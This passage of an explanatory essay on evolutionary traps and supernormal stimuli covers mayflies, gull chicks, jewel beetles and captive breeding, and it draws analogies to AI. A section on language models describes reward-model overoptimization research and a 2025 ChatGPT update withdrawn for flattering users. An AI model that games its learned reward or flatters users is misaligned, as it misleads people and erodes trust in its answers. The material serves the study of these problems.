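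To find out what attracted the mayflies, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted the insects that landed on a ten-centimetre square of each sheet in 30 seconds. The table adds up 24 of these counts for one species on a single evening in May 1997.

| Surface | Brightness, relative to foil | Polarization of reflected light | Mayflies landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | 651 |
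| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | 29 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 100% | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 100% | 3% | 2 |

The black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic, so brightness can't explain the difference. Smell can't explain it either, because a white sheet of the same plastic attracted almost no mayflies on other evenings. The sheets were also equally warm. When the researchers held the black plastic upright, so that the light it reflected was no longer horizontally polarized, the mayflies did not swarm over it. The attraction was specific to breeding. When the mayflies finished for the night and looked for somewhere to roost, they settled on all the materials without a clear preference.

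These tests identify the cue, but they compare the sheets only with each other, not with the creek. Forgan, Cohen Suárez and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling the visual cues of an evolutionary trap for aquatic insects* that natural waters polarize roughly 30% to 80% of the light they reflect, while some artificial surfaces polarize 95% or more. Such a surface may therefore attract mayflies more than real water does, much as certain beer bottles attract male jewel beetles more than real females do.

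This misleading cue does not trap every aquatic insect species that might use it. Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, set out wet and dry trays with high and low polarization beside rivers, pools and canals in western Mexico. At every location, only some of the species present were attracted to the false-water surfaces. Some species preferred trays that contained real water, and others responded to colour. The researchers recorded perching, patrolling and fighting, almost entirely by males, so the study provides little evidence about where females lay their eggs.

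### Changing only the environment back

If the environment caused a failure, changing the environment alone should restore the old behaviour. If the animals had changed, for example through disease or inbreeding, removing a lamp or covering a road should make little difference. Repairing the environment can therefore test the cause of the failure as well as protect the animals.

Kriska and colleagues ran the quickest test of this kind. When they covered part of the black plastic with another material, the mayflies stopped breeding over that part but carried on over the rest. When they removed the cover, breeding there resumed. They also netted mayflies from above the black plastic and released them onto the other sheets, but the insects left and returned to the black plastic. When the researchers released them onto a second black sheet instead, they began breeding there. The same insects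 behaved differently on different surfaces within one evening, so neither evolution nor a gain in ability can explain the difference.

Solar panels also reflect polarized light and attract insects looking for water. Horváth, Blahó and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing the maladaptive attractiveness of solar panels to polarotactic insects*, found that white borders and grids made panels 10 to 26 times less attractive to these insects. According to a summary on the Czech environmental site Enviweb, the grid reduced a panel's performance by about 1.8%, and the study measured attraction but not breeding success. Textured coatings, the subject of *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution*, are another way to remove the false signal.

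Forgan and colleagues tested how much white a surface needs. On six summer evenings beside a river in Virginia, they set out oil-filled black trays with different patterns of white lines. Painting 2.2% of the surface white cut catches of long-legged flies, the most common family, by 57.6%. Further white lines brought smaller reductions, and dividing the black area into separate pieces made no difference for these flies. For other aquatic flies, dividing the black area reduced catches when 2.2% of the tray was white but increased them when 6.5% was. A repair that works for one kind of insect may therefore not work for another.

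The evidence from turtle beaches is weaker because several things changed at once. Florida's wildlife agency has promoted lamps that point downward and emit longer-wavelength light, which attracts hatchlings less. More than 83 coastal municipalities have adopted its recommendations. Robertson and Blumstein report a hundredfold rise in green turtle nests, but they credit the rise to the lighting programme together with other conservation work. Nest counts are also slow to reflect hatchling survival. *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems* explains that turtles take decades to mature, so the long-term effect of deaths from artificial light is hard to measure.

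Comparing individual nests avoids that delay. In the Pinellas County survey, McNally and colleagues recorded 23 nests with barriers that blocked artificial light. Hatchlings went astray at five of them (22%), compared with 372 of the other 1,025 (36%). The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few shielded nests it could easily be due to chance. The researchers warn that amber lamps can still mislead hatchlings, so changing a lamp's colour without shielding it may only partly solve the problem.

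A repair can also add a better cue and leave the misleading one in place. Some mayflies that swarm over rivers at night fly up to the lamps on bridges and then lay their eggs on the road. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* showed that a fairly weak torch beam could attract them even under the brighter bridge lamps. Robertson and Blumstein describe a later trial in which lamps at the base of a bridge kept the insects near the water, where they laid their eggs successfully. Successful egg-laying is stronger evidence than a fall in attraction, because it is the outcome the mayflies' behaviour evolved to produce.

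Some traps have to be fixed by improving what the animals find when they follow a cue, rather than by changing the cue. Young African penguins travel to feed in cold, plankton-rich water, which used to hold plenty of sardines and anchovies. Overfishing has depleted these fish, but the penguins still go there. Limited experimental closures of fisheries improved the survival of penguin chicks and raised population growth by up to one percentage point a year. This shows that more fish help penguins, but it is only indirect evidence about the young birds' journeys.

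Farmers have also set traps on purpose. *Trojan Females and Judas Goats* describes how researchers identified the plant chemicals that attract stem-boring moths, then looked for plants that give off many of these chemicals but are poor food for the larvae. When farmers grow these plants around a food crop, the plants draw the moths away to lay eggs where the larvae won't develop. Moths that had been reproducing successfully began to fail because the farmers changed what was growing in the field.

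White lines on a solar panel might repel insects for some reason unrelated to the false signal of water, so the fact that they work does not prove that the signal attracted the insects. The mayfly tests are more convincing because they compared surfaces that differed in polarization but matched in brightness, smell or warmth. They show that changing the surroundings was enough to cause or prevent the failure in insects whose instincts stayed the same. Those instincts are still part of the explanation, since an insect that ignored polarized light would not have landed on the plastic.

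In all these cases, the animals responded to the new surroundings in ways that had already evolved. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes this as common when an animal first encounters something new, whatever it may learn later. The environment changed after these animals had learned, whereas many captive animals grow up in the new environment.

### Wrong target, missing information or lost skill

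The mayflies on the road are the clearest example of goal failure. They swarm, mate and lay eggs as they would over a creek, but their eggs die. Their goal could still be to find water, with the road mistaken for a stream, or it could be to find horizontally polarized light. The second description may be more accurate, because the females touched the asphalt several times before laying and the dry surface did not stop them. We can't tell from their behaviour alone which is right, just as we can't tell whether the medical AI's wrong choice came from a false belief or a wrong goal. Both descriptions fit the definition of goal failure used here, which depends on what the behaviour was selected to achieve.

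Equal-preference traps are less clear evidence of a wrong target. The bird in the sprayed wood cannot see that the insects will be missing, and a bird that cared only about how many chicks it raised would choose just as badly with the same information. This is still a goal failure by the definition, because the bird competently chooses a nesting site that is no longer good for raising chicks. But it fails because of the limits on what it can detect, and a visible sign of the insecticide might be enough to correct its choice.

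At least 18 species of burrow-nesting petrel fly toward artificial lights, then become disoriented and have to land, sometimes dying in large numbers. Their attraction to the lights is a goal failure, and the disorientation that follows is a capability failure. Waterbirds that try to land on solar panels, apparently mistaking them for lakes, may fully control their flight until they hit the surface. If an animal hits an artificial object because it didn't detect it, the failure is in perception, and there is no preference to explain.

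## Why do some artificial objects attract animals more than the real thing?

Some artificial surfaces may attract mayflies more than a real stream does. A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated object that draws a stronger response than the natural object for which the response evolved. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) gives examples from many kinds of animal. Female widowbirds prefer males whose tails experimenters have lengthened. Female least auklets, small seabirds, prefer males with a crest, although no male of their species grows one.

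A preference like the auklet's can stay hidden for generations because nothing in the animal's surroundings reveals it. When a suitable object appears, the animal may choose it over the real thing.

### Gull chicks and the red rod

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half. When newly hatched chicks peck at the patch, the parent brings up food. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen used this behaviour to study what an inexperienced animal responds to. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), he argued that inborn responses depend on a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, and that the animal ignores the rest. For example, a robin defending its territory will attack a bundle of red feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. For gulls, he cited an earlier test in which two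 chicks pecked 66 times at a stuffed head with a red patch and 26 times at one whose patch the experimenter had painted yellow.

Tinbergen's own experiment used model heads with patches of different colours, and its results were less clear than most textbooks suggest. In the original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later blamed the design, because he had shown the red model more often than the others and the chicks might have lost interest in it. According to a *Nature* news story reposted in Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, he then showed red and black equally often, found that chicks preferred red, and used the result to calculate a correction for the earlier data. He explained the correction at first, but his 1951 and 1953 books presented the corrected figures as the original data.

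Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, were the first to run the experiment as the books described it, using replicas of the original models. They also repeated the flawed version, showing the red model more often than the others. In that version, the chicks' interest in red fell disproportionately, and it was not the favourite. When all the models were shown equally often, red came first and the order of the other colours stayed the same, so Tinbergen's conclusion about colour was right even though he had reported the experiment badly.

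Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found the supernormal stimulus in a separate series of tests, published in 1950. They showed newly hatched chicks a range of slightly altered models and counted the pecks. The most effective model was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looked little like a gull.

Ross-Smith tested statistically whether the rod's advantage could be due to chance, which Tinbergen and Perdeck had not done. She used the lesser black-backed gull, a close relative of the species they studied. Her 31 chicks were about a day old on average and had never seen a parent, because they had hatched in an incubator. In 30 seconds, they pecked an average of 21.7 times at the rod and 17.1 times at a card model of an adult's head. This 27% difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

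She then tested the rod's features individually. One group of 22 chicks saw ordinary model heads with one feature of the rod added. Another group of 22 saw heads with all but one of the rod's features. The table shows the average number of pecks in 30 seconds.

| Feature | Head with only this feature added | Head with all the features except this one |
|---|---|---|
| White stripes | 17.1 | 14.1 |
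| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| Double length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thin bill | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| *For comparison: ordinary head* | *10.4* | *20.1* |
| *For comparison: red rod* | *20.9* | *22.0* |

Adding white stripes to an ordinary head raised the count more than adding any other feature did, and leaving them out lowered it the most. The ordinary head has no white stripes, so the chicks were not simply responding to an exaggerated version of their parents' bills.

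The comparison rows also show how much the effect depends on the setting. In the second group, the ordinary head drew almost twice as many pecks as in the first, and the rod did not draw significantly more than the head. Ross-Smith suggests that a series of highly attractive models may have raised the chicks' general level of pecking. The ordinary head was a flat piece of card that neither called nor offered food, so the experiments show that chicks can peck more at a rod than at a model of a parent, but not that they would peck more at a rod than at a real parent.

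Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod worked because a chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's bill from below, where the red patch looks long and thin. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of the underside of a gull's head, which drew 16.2 pecks, far fewer than the rod and no more than the side view. The explanation also does not account for the rod's stripes, or for species such as the black-headed gull, whose chicks show the effect although adults have no red patch.

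Another possibility is that the chicks take the rod for food. Worms and small fish can be thin, reddish and striped, and young chicks eat both. In an earlier study that Ross-Smith cites, chicks called to models of real heads but were fairly quiet while pecking at rods. In her own feeding tests, chicks chose food that was striped, red or thin. If this explanation is right, the rod is an exaggerated worm, and comparing it with a parent's bill is misleading. The chick still pecks competently at something that will never feed it, but it has mistaken the rod for food rather than for a bill.

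### Beetles and beer bottles

In 1983, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Robertson and Blumstein explain that a male judges a possible mate by her size, reddish-brown colour and bumpy surface. The bottles were brown and much larger than a female, with small bumps around the base. Males mobbed them and ignored fertile females nearby.

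This is a clearer goal failure than the gull chick's because the males passed over real females that were available. They could still find, approach and mount what attracted them. After the manufacturer removed the bumps from the design, the males went back to mating with females. Like the covers that Kriska and colleagues laid over black plastic, the redesign changed the object without changing the insects, though it was not a controlled experiment.

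### How a preference can peak outside past experience

Psychologists can produce a similar effect, known as peak shift, by training. They reward an animal for responding to one stimulus, such as a particular wavelength of light, but not for responding to a similar one, such as a slightly shorter wavelength. The animal may then respond most strongly to a stimulus it has never met that differs even more from the unrewarded one, such as a wavelength slightly longer than the rewarded one.

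Suppose an animal learns to approach discs of size 5 and to avoid discs of size 4. Both lessons generalize, meaning that they spread to similar sizes and become weaker with distance. If each spreads in a bell-shaped curve, and the lesson about avoidance is slightly weaker, the animal's net response to a disc of size x might be:

exp(−(x − 5)² / 4.5) − 0.8 · exp(−(x − 4)² / 4.5)

| Size | Tendency to approach | Tendency to avoid | Net response |
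|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.33 | **0.47** |
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The animal prefers size 6, which it has never seen, to size 5, which earned every reward. Going from 5 to 6 lowers the tendency to approach by 0.20 but the tendency to avoid by 0.31. Preference peaks at about 5.8. Without the training on size 4, it would peak at 5.

In this model the preference has a limit, and a disc of size 8 scores only 0.11. Ross-Smith found a similar limit when she varied the rod's thickness. Chicks pecked about 13 times at a rod 1 mm thick, almost 19 times at rods of 3 and 4.5 mm, and fewer than 16 times at one of 12 mm.

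Other rules would have no such limit. An animal could also tell the two training discs apart by subtracting 4.5 from the size and approaching if the result is positive. This rule gives 0.5 for size 5, 1.5 for size 6 and 15.5 for size 20. Both rules are correct for every disc the animal has met and, as with the flight-booking assistant, they differ only when new options arrive.

Peak shift does not explain everything about supernormal stimuli. A chick from an incubator has had no training, so it cannot have learned its preference for the rod. *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* describes a similar case in domestic chickens, where 35 newly hatched chicks first approached the larger red object and 11 the smaller. Natural selection might have the same effect as training, by favouring chicks that responded to the right things and ignored the wrong ones.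 In a 2003 review of research on generalization, Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist argued that the inborn and learned effects are essentially the same. Ross-Smith places them on a continuum, according to how much they depend on experience. She also notes the objection that peak shift can only exaggerate features that already exist. It could explain a taste for longer tails, but not a least auklet's taste for a crest.

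### Preferences that nobody selected for

In 1993, Enquist and Anthony Arak used simple neural networks as crude models of an animal's recognition system to show how such preferences might arise. They selected the networks over many generations for their ability to tell images of suitable mates from other images. Some of the resulting networks responded more strongly to exaggerated images, which were not used in the selection, than to the images they had evolved to recognise.

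Selection had acted only on the networks' responses to a small set of images, so it affected their responses to other images only as a by-product. The same is true of real animals, because a species meets only a small share of all possible objects during its evolution. When Enquist and Arak let the images evolve too, those that happened to match a network's bias had an advantage, so the images became more extreme without conveying anything more useful.

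These networks were far simpler than a bird's visual system and had learned from far fewer images. They show that a recognition system can acquire a preference that was not selected for, but not that gulls or auklets acquired theirs this way. The main alternative explanation is that selection favoured the preference because it served another purpose. In several kinds of fish, for example, females prefer red males even in species whose males are not red. Red often indicates nutritious food, so the preference may have evolved for feeding and carried over to mating. The chicks' preference for the worm-like rod could have a similar origin. Ross-Smith found some support for this explanation but could not rule out that the preference was a by-product of the chicks' nervous system.

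The two accounts agree on the points that matter for goal failure, which are that the preference exists before the artificial object does and that the animal needs no new ability to act on that preference.

### Images made for a network

Researchers can look for supernormal stimuli more systematically in an artificial network than in a gull. *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) describes how they do this with networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. They choose one artificial neuron and look for the image that activates it most. Starting with random noise or a photograph, they calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activity, change all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeat. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

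The results often look unlike any photograph. A neuron that responds to dogs' snouts may yield an image filled with snouts but no whole dogs. Evans compares these images to superstimuli in animal research because they are simplified, lie outside the training data and cause intense activity. The images also depend on what the network learned to distinguish. A network trained on a collection with 120 breeds of dog tends to produce dogs, while one trained on pictures of places tends to produce arches and windows.

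A similar method works on living brains. In 2019, Carlos Ponce and colleagues recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys while a computer generated images. The computer kept the images that made a neuron fire most and recombined them into new ones. After many rounds, the synthetic images could make the neuron fire more than natural photographs did.

Both experiments show that a detector can respond most strongly to something far from what it normally detects, even when the detector hasn't changed. Neither shows a goal failure, because a single neuron doesn't pursue goals. The consequences depend on whether an agent acts on the detector's output.

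### When a model optimizes for a learned judge

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict how people would rate a reply. Its score is a proxy for the reply's quality, and like a chick's visual system, the reward model can respond strongly to things unlike any it has encountered. A language model that tries many replies may find one that scores highly but that people would dislike.

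Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to rate every reply would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then optimized a language model's replies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

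One of their methods is simple enough to calculate. The language model writes n replies, and the developers keep the one with the highest score from the small reward model. Let d measure how far this selection moves the replies from the model's usual ones, with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues found that true quality, as judged by the large model, roughly followed the formula d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results are:

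| Replies to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 2.00 | **1.00** |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 replies is therefore no better than choosing from about six, even though the winning reply scores much higher. In the real experiment, this problem was smaller with larger reward models. The study's weakness is that both judges were networks, so it measured disagreement between two models rather than people's opinions.

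A 2025 incident suggests that the problem also arises in products. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's routine tests before release. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the incident is weaker evidence about the cause than the controlled experiment.

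### Who finds the extreme object?

A hidden preference does no harm until something triggers it, and in many cases the trigger appears by chance. Brewers wanted bottles that were easy to hold, and road builders wanted a smooth surface. Neither was trying to attract insects, and the insects did nothing to create the objects.

Another organism may also supply the attractive object. Tinbergen and Perdeck found their red rod by trying one model after another. Evans suggests that artists do something similar when they adjust a drawing until it has the effect they want on a viewer. The organism does not have to be intelligent, because natural selection can produce the object. Jellyfish have no brain, but *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* describes one whose glowing lures provoke strong, aggressive responses from young rockfish. The lures seem to work as a supernormal stimulus.

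An exaggerated signal works only if it matches the biases of the animal that receives it. Biologists have often described cuckoo chicks as supernormal stimuli, because their large, colourful mouths and intense calls can draw a stronger response from foster parents than the parents' own chicks do. But *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, did not bring their chicks more food when researchers played cuckoo calls, and that males brought less.

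Finally, an agent may find the object through its own search, as people did when they learned to make very sweet food. This is the only case in which the agent that fails needs much capability, because it must produce or discover options beyond those it was selected or trained on. A more capable agent can search further. The flattering assistant described earlier fits this pattern if it works out for itself which reply will earn the highest rating.

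Language models trained with reward models are harder to classify. When developers pick the reply that the reward model scores highest out of 22,000, a more powerful search finds the extreme reply, but the language model doesn't change. When they use the scores to train the model further, it gets better at producing high-scoring replies, so both its skill and its behaviour change. Studies that call both methods "optimization" can therefore seem to show that smarter models fail more, even though some of them only varied the amount of searching, with a fixed model.

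Greater ability could also help an animal notice its mistake. Ross-Smith tested chicks that had spent time with their parents before she collected them. The heavier chicks, which were probably older, pecked less at flat card heads and more at realistic models and real heads than the lighter ones did. They had probably begun to learn what their parents looked like. Jewel beetles on bottles apparently had not begun to learn what females looked like.

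## Why do animals fail to breed in captivity, and captive-bred animals fail in the wild?

Zoos, fish farms and breeding centres move animals into surroundings unlike those they evolved in, and conservation programmes later release some of their descendants into the wild. Neither move makes an animal more intelligent, so captivity is a natural experiment on the effect of the environment. The experiment is imperfect because captivity can also change the animals. For example, *Long-term impacts of captivity on skull morphology and endocranial volume* (2025) reports changes in skull shape and braincase volume in a captive-bred marsupial carnivore.

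Many captive animals do not breed, and many released ones soon die. Goal failure is only one possible explanation. The table lists five causes, several of which can act on the same animal.

| Cause | Example | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cue | Giant pandas that get no choice of partner | Usually neither, because the animal can breed and does so once the cue is present |
| Redirected target | Hand-reared cranes that court people | Goal failure |
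| Skill never learned | Zoo-born carnivores that cannot hunt | Capability failure |
| Bodily stress or diet | White rhinos on feed that mimics a hormone | Capability failure, in the body rather than in behaviour |
| New selection over generations | Hatchery fish that leave fewer offspring in rivers | Depends on which trait has changed |

### Pandas with and without a choice

Wild giant pandas choose their mates, but in captivity managers choose the pairs, mainly to limit inbreeding. Keepers often put one male with one female, and *Combined urine metabolomics and 16S rDNA sequencing analyses reveals physiological mechanism* (2022) reports that most pandas paired this way show no strong sexual interest.

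*Free mate choice enhances conservation breeding in the endangered giant panda* (Martin-Wintle, Shepherdson and colleagues, 2015) tested whether captive pandas breed poorly partly because they can't choose their mates. At a breeding centre in Sichuan, pandas lived in adjoining enclosures and could interact with their neighbours through bars. One to three days before a planned mating, observers watched each animal for half an hour and counted a neighbour as preferred if it received more than 60% of the animal's attention. Managers then paired the pandas according to a genetic plan, so only some got the partner they preferred.

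In 12 pairs, each animal preferred the other. Ten of these pairs mated and nine produced cubs. In another 11 pairs, only one animal preferred the other. Six of these pairs mated and three produced cubs. In the remaining three pairs, neither animal preferred the other, and none mated.

Three pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but a larger comparison found the same pattern. Females mated in 72% of 25 pairings with a male they preferred and in 31% of 16 pairings with one they did not. But the managers did not assign partners at random. Males in the mutually preferring pairs averaged 124 kg, compared with 96 kg in the pairs without any preference, so the males' size may explain part of the difference in mating.

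The pandas in the successful pairs had partners they wanted, but their enclosures and training were no better than those of the rest, so the missing cue best describes this case. One could also call it a mild goal failure, because the same choosiness does more harm in captivity. A wild panda that rejects a male may meet another, while a captive panda that rejects its only partner may lose the whole breeding season. But the panda is still looking for a suitable mate, and the remedy is to offer it more candidates without changing its preferences.

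Upbringing may also matter. After a successful mating, females reared by their parents produced a cub 81% of the time, compared with 66% for hand-reared females. Courtship problems can't explain that gap, because all these females had mated.

The panda's reputation for failing to breed in captivity is partly out of date. *Effects of Different Nursing Methods on the Behavioral Response* (2021) describes the captive population as basically self-sustaining, although natural mating is still poor. Breeding centres often inseminate females artificially after a natural mating, so population growth is weak evidence that the pandas' mating behaviour has recovered.

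### Rhinos and their feed

Southern white rhinos born in captivity also breed poorly, and the leading explanation is their food. Wild white rhinos eat grass, but zoo feed often contains soy and alfalfa, which are rich in phytoestrogens, plant compounds that resemble the hormone oestrogen. In *Estrogenicity of captive southern white rhinoceros diets and their association with fertility*, Tubbs, Moley and colleagues (2016) compared nine institutions and found that females were less fertile if they were born where the feed was more oestrogenic. This suggests that the harm may occur early in life or in the womb.

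Greater one-horned rhinos eat similar feed in captivity without the same loss of fertility. In laboratory tests, plant oestrogens activated their hormone receptors less strongly.

San Diego Zoo has also tried changing the environment back. In 2014, its nutritionists cut the soy and alfalfa pellets and introduced a grass-based pellet. The zoo's *Rhino Born Thanks to Science* reports that two females became pregnant about two years later. In all, females that had not successfully reproduced before had three pregnancies and two healthy calves. The zoo had no comparison group on the old feed, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

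Williams, Ybarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gut Microbiota and Phytoestrogen-Associated Infertility in Southern White Rhinoceros*, analysed dung from six female white rhinos and two one-horned rhinos. The white rhinos that excreted the most strongly oestrogenic mixtures had the highest fertility, which seems to contradict the theory. The researchers suggest that these females may get rid of more of the compounds and so keep less in their blood. However, in sheep and cattle the amount excreted generally rises with the amount in the blood, which counts against this explanation.

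On a rival account, females lack opportunities to breed, and the years without a pregnancy then damage their reproductive tracts. *The Effect of Long Non-Reproductive Periods on the Genital Health* examined 54 female white rhinos with ultrasound and hormone tests and found reproductive tract disease in 56% of them. Of the females that had never had a calf, 76% had never been bred, and the older ones had more advanced disease.

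Neither account suggests that white rhinos seek the wrong thing. A rhino with a damaged reproductive tract could choose a perfect mate and still have no calf. Diet may affect other zoo animals in a similar way. *The association between diet estrogenicity in exotic felids and poor spermatozoa quality* (2025) found that three kinds of sperm defect were more common in tigers on more oestrogenic diets, although diet accounted for only about 28% of the variation in one of them.

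### Does being born in captivity make breeding harder?

An adult caught in the wild and put in a zoo experiences the shift in environment after learning, while an animal born in the zoo experiences it during learning. *A meta-analysis of birth-origin effects on reproduction in diverse captive environments* (Farquharson, Hogg and Grueber, 2018) compared how well the two groups reproduce in captivity. It combined 115 comparisons from 39 papers, covering 44 species of invertebrates, fish, birds and mammals.

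The captive-born animals had 42% lower odds of success than the wild-born ones, with a plausible range of 10% to 64% lower. If half of the wild-born animals succeeded at some stage of reproduction, for example, about 37% of the captive-born ones would. The range widened to include no difference when the researchers accounted for similarities between related species.

The effect also varied with the setting. In fish and shellfish farming, captive-born animals had 77% lower odds. In conservation programmes and research colonies, their estimated odds were 32% and 29% lower, but both estimates were compatible with no difference.

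Farquharson and colleagues found no clear effect of captive birth on fertility or hatching. The clearest losses were in the quality and survival of the young, where the odds were about 70% lower. This pattern fits poor parenting, inbreeding or bad nutrition better than the idea that captive-born animals usually court the wrong targets, which should most affect whether they breed at all.

The data can't show which of these is responsible. A simpler possibility is that wild-caught adults have already survived natural selection, while captivity keeps alive some weak animals that would have died young in the wild. Captive-born animals could then do worse on average even if growing up in captivity did them no harm.

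Reproduction can also improve when a population stays in captivity for many generations. In the houbara bustard, a large bird that breeders raise to restock hunted populations, *Reproductive performance in houbara bustard* (2021) found that females laid more eggs, and males produced more and better-swimming sperm, as the number of generations in captivity rose. The breeders use artificial insemination, which may have favoured males with plentiful sperm and allows males to father chicks even if they are bad at courtship.

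### Birds that court the wrong species

Hand-reared birds provide much better evidence of goal failure. In sexual imprinting, a young bird learns what a mate should look like from whoever raises it. This learning takes place during a short period early in life and creates a strong, lasting preference. In the wild, the animals that feed a chick almost always belong to its own species, so their appearance is a reliable guide to what a suitable mate looks like, but this is no longer true when humans raise the chick.

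The biologist Klaus Immelmann had Bengalese finches raise zebra finches. *In humans, only attractive females fulfil their sexually imprinted preferences*, a paper that compares people with birds, recounts that the zebra finches later sought Bengalese finches as mates, even when they had shared the nest with siblings of their own species and had adults of that species all around them. So the young birds had seen the right target but learned a different one from the birds that raised them.

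The best-known imprinted bird is Tex, a female whooping crane who hatched at San Antonio Zoo in 1967. Journey North's *Dancing With the Cranes* explains that she needed hand-rearing because of health problems. She did not meet another whooping crane until she was nearly adult. The species was then close to extinction, so every female mattered. But Tex "wouldn't dance with cranes", George Archibald, a co-founder of the International Crane Foundation, told UPI (1982).

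Archibald therefore courted her himself. He flapped his arms and jumped to imitate the cranes' mating dance, which helps bring a female into breeding condition, while colleagues supplied semen for artificial insemination. In 1982, he spent an average of 16 hours a day with her for six weeks. By his count, she took seven breeding seasons to produce a chick, Gee Whiz. Gee Whiz's family has since grown to 178 cranes, according to the International Crane Foundation's *Honoring Gee Whiz a Father of Whooping Crane Conservation*.

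Tex could dance and was able to produce a chick, but she courted a human, Archibald, who could not father one. Her preference was also surprisingly specific. In an interview in Audubon's *The Man Who Saves Cranes*, Archibald described two other men who had taken his place in earlier years. Tex shied away from one of them, even though he danced with her every day for two months.

A much larger experiment with the same species gave a similar result. *Population recovery techniques in North America using captive-reared cranes* (Lewis, 1999) describes how American and Canadian wildlife agencies put 289 whooping crane eggs into the nests of wild sandhill cranes, a related species, between 1975 and 1988. The foster parents raised the chicks and led them on migration from Idaho to New Mexico. None of the whooping cranes paired. Lewis reports that they appeared to have imprinted on sandhill cranes.

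These birds grew up in the wild with competent parents of another species, so captivity didn't deprive them of exercise, natural food or a migration route. The evidence that their mating preference was redirected is imperfect, because many of the birds died and the survivors may have had few potential mates of their own kind. Still, imprinting explains why birds that could fly from Idaho to New Mexico formed no pairs in more than a decade.

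Hand-rearing affects some birds more than others. *Hidden impacts of conservation management on fertility of the critically endangered kākāpō* (2023) reports lower fertility in hand-reared males of this flightless New Zealand parrot and suggests sexual imprinting as the cause. One male hand-reared alone from three to 15 weeks of age has apparently been unable to mate. Another male with a similar upbringing had mated with females but fertilised no eggs by 2019, which could be due to partial imprinting, poor technique or poor sperm. Females hand-reared alone have shown no obvious harm.

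The same paper notes that imprinted male falcons show no interest in female birds. Pet parrots, too, can have intact sexual behaviour but direct it at the wrong target. *What are the priority welfare issues facing parrots in captivity?* (2024) lists regurgitating food onto the owner among the abnormal sexual behaviours of hand-reared birds.

### Raising cranes in costume

If the cause is what a chick sees early in life, changing what it sees should prevent the failure. Costume-rearing, which Lewis describes in detail, is based on this idea. Keepers wear crane costumes and do not speak near the chicks. They use a stuffed crane's head to teach the chicks to feed, and keep them warm with a stuffed adult in a brooding posture and a heat lamp above it. They also play recorded brood calls, and live cranes in the next pen serve as models of the chicks' own species. The chicks see people without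 costumes only during stressful events such as medical examinations.

Conservationists released 151 captive-reared whooping cranes in Florida between 1993 and May 1998, some raised by costumed keepers and others by crane parents. By 1998, five young pairs held territories and had built nests but had not yet laid eggs. The 289 eggs placed in sandhill crane nests had led to no pairs. The projects used different regions and release methods, but one would expect this contrast if early experience sets the target.

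Costumes also affect survival, for reasons that have little to do with mating. In the 1970s, researchers abruptly released 14 hand-reared sandhill cranes in Florida, and none lived four months. Of 38 costume-reared sandhill cranes released in Upper Michigan, at least 84% were alive a year later. The Michigan team also raised the chicks at the release site, showed them wild foods and released them near wild cranes, so the costumes can't account for all of the difference. In a larger study in Mississippi, costume-reared and parent-reared cranes survived about equally well.

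Costume-rearing can produce misdirected attachments of its own. In one early group, costume-reared cranes showed little fear of people at first, and the keepers had to chase and shout at them. Conservationists have also used such an attachment. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* (2014) describes young whooping cranes that imprinted so strongly on the costume that they followed costumed pilots in an ultralight aircraft on their first migration.

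A crane with the right target can still lack other abilities. *Effects of rearing environment on behavior of captive-reared whooping cranes* considers whether captive-reared birds reproduce poorly because their rearing does not prepare them to be effective parents. In the study, chicks raised by costumed keepers spent more time standing still than chicks raised by adult cranes, but the researchers did not test whether the chicks later became worse parents. The International Crane Foundation has since begun releasing crane-raised chicks and expects to wait at least five years to learn how well they breed.

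### Released animals that lack a skill

The most influential figures on releasing captive animals into the wild come from a 2008 review of carnivores by Kristen Jule and colleagues at the University of Exeter. It covered more than 2,000 animals of 17 species in 45 projects, according to Discover's *Recall of the Wild*. About one in three captive-born carnivores survived, compared with 53% of relocated wild-caught ones.

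Nearly half of the wild-caught carnivores also died, although they had grown up hunting for themselves. An unfamiliar place is evidently dangerous even for an experienced animal, so captivity can explain only the gap of about 20 percentage points between the two groups. Even that gap may partly reflect differences between the species and sites, because the projects did not assign animals at random.

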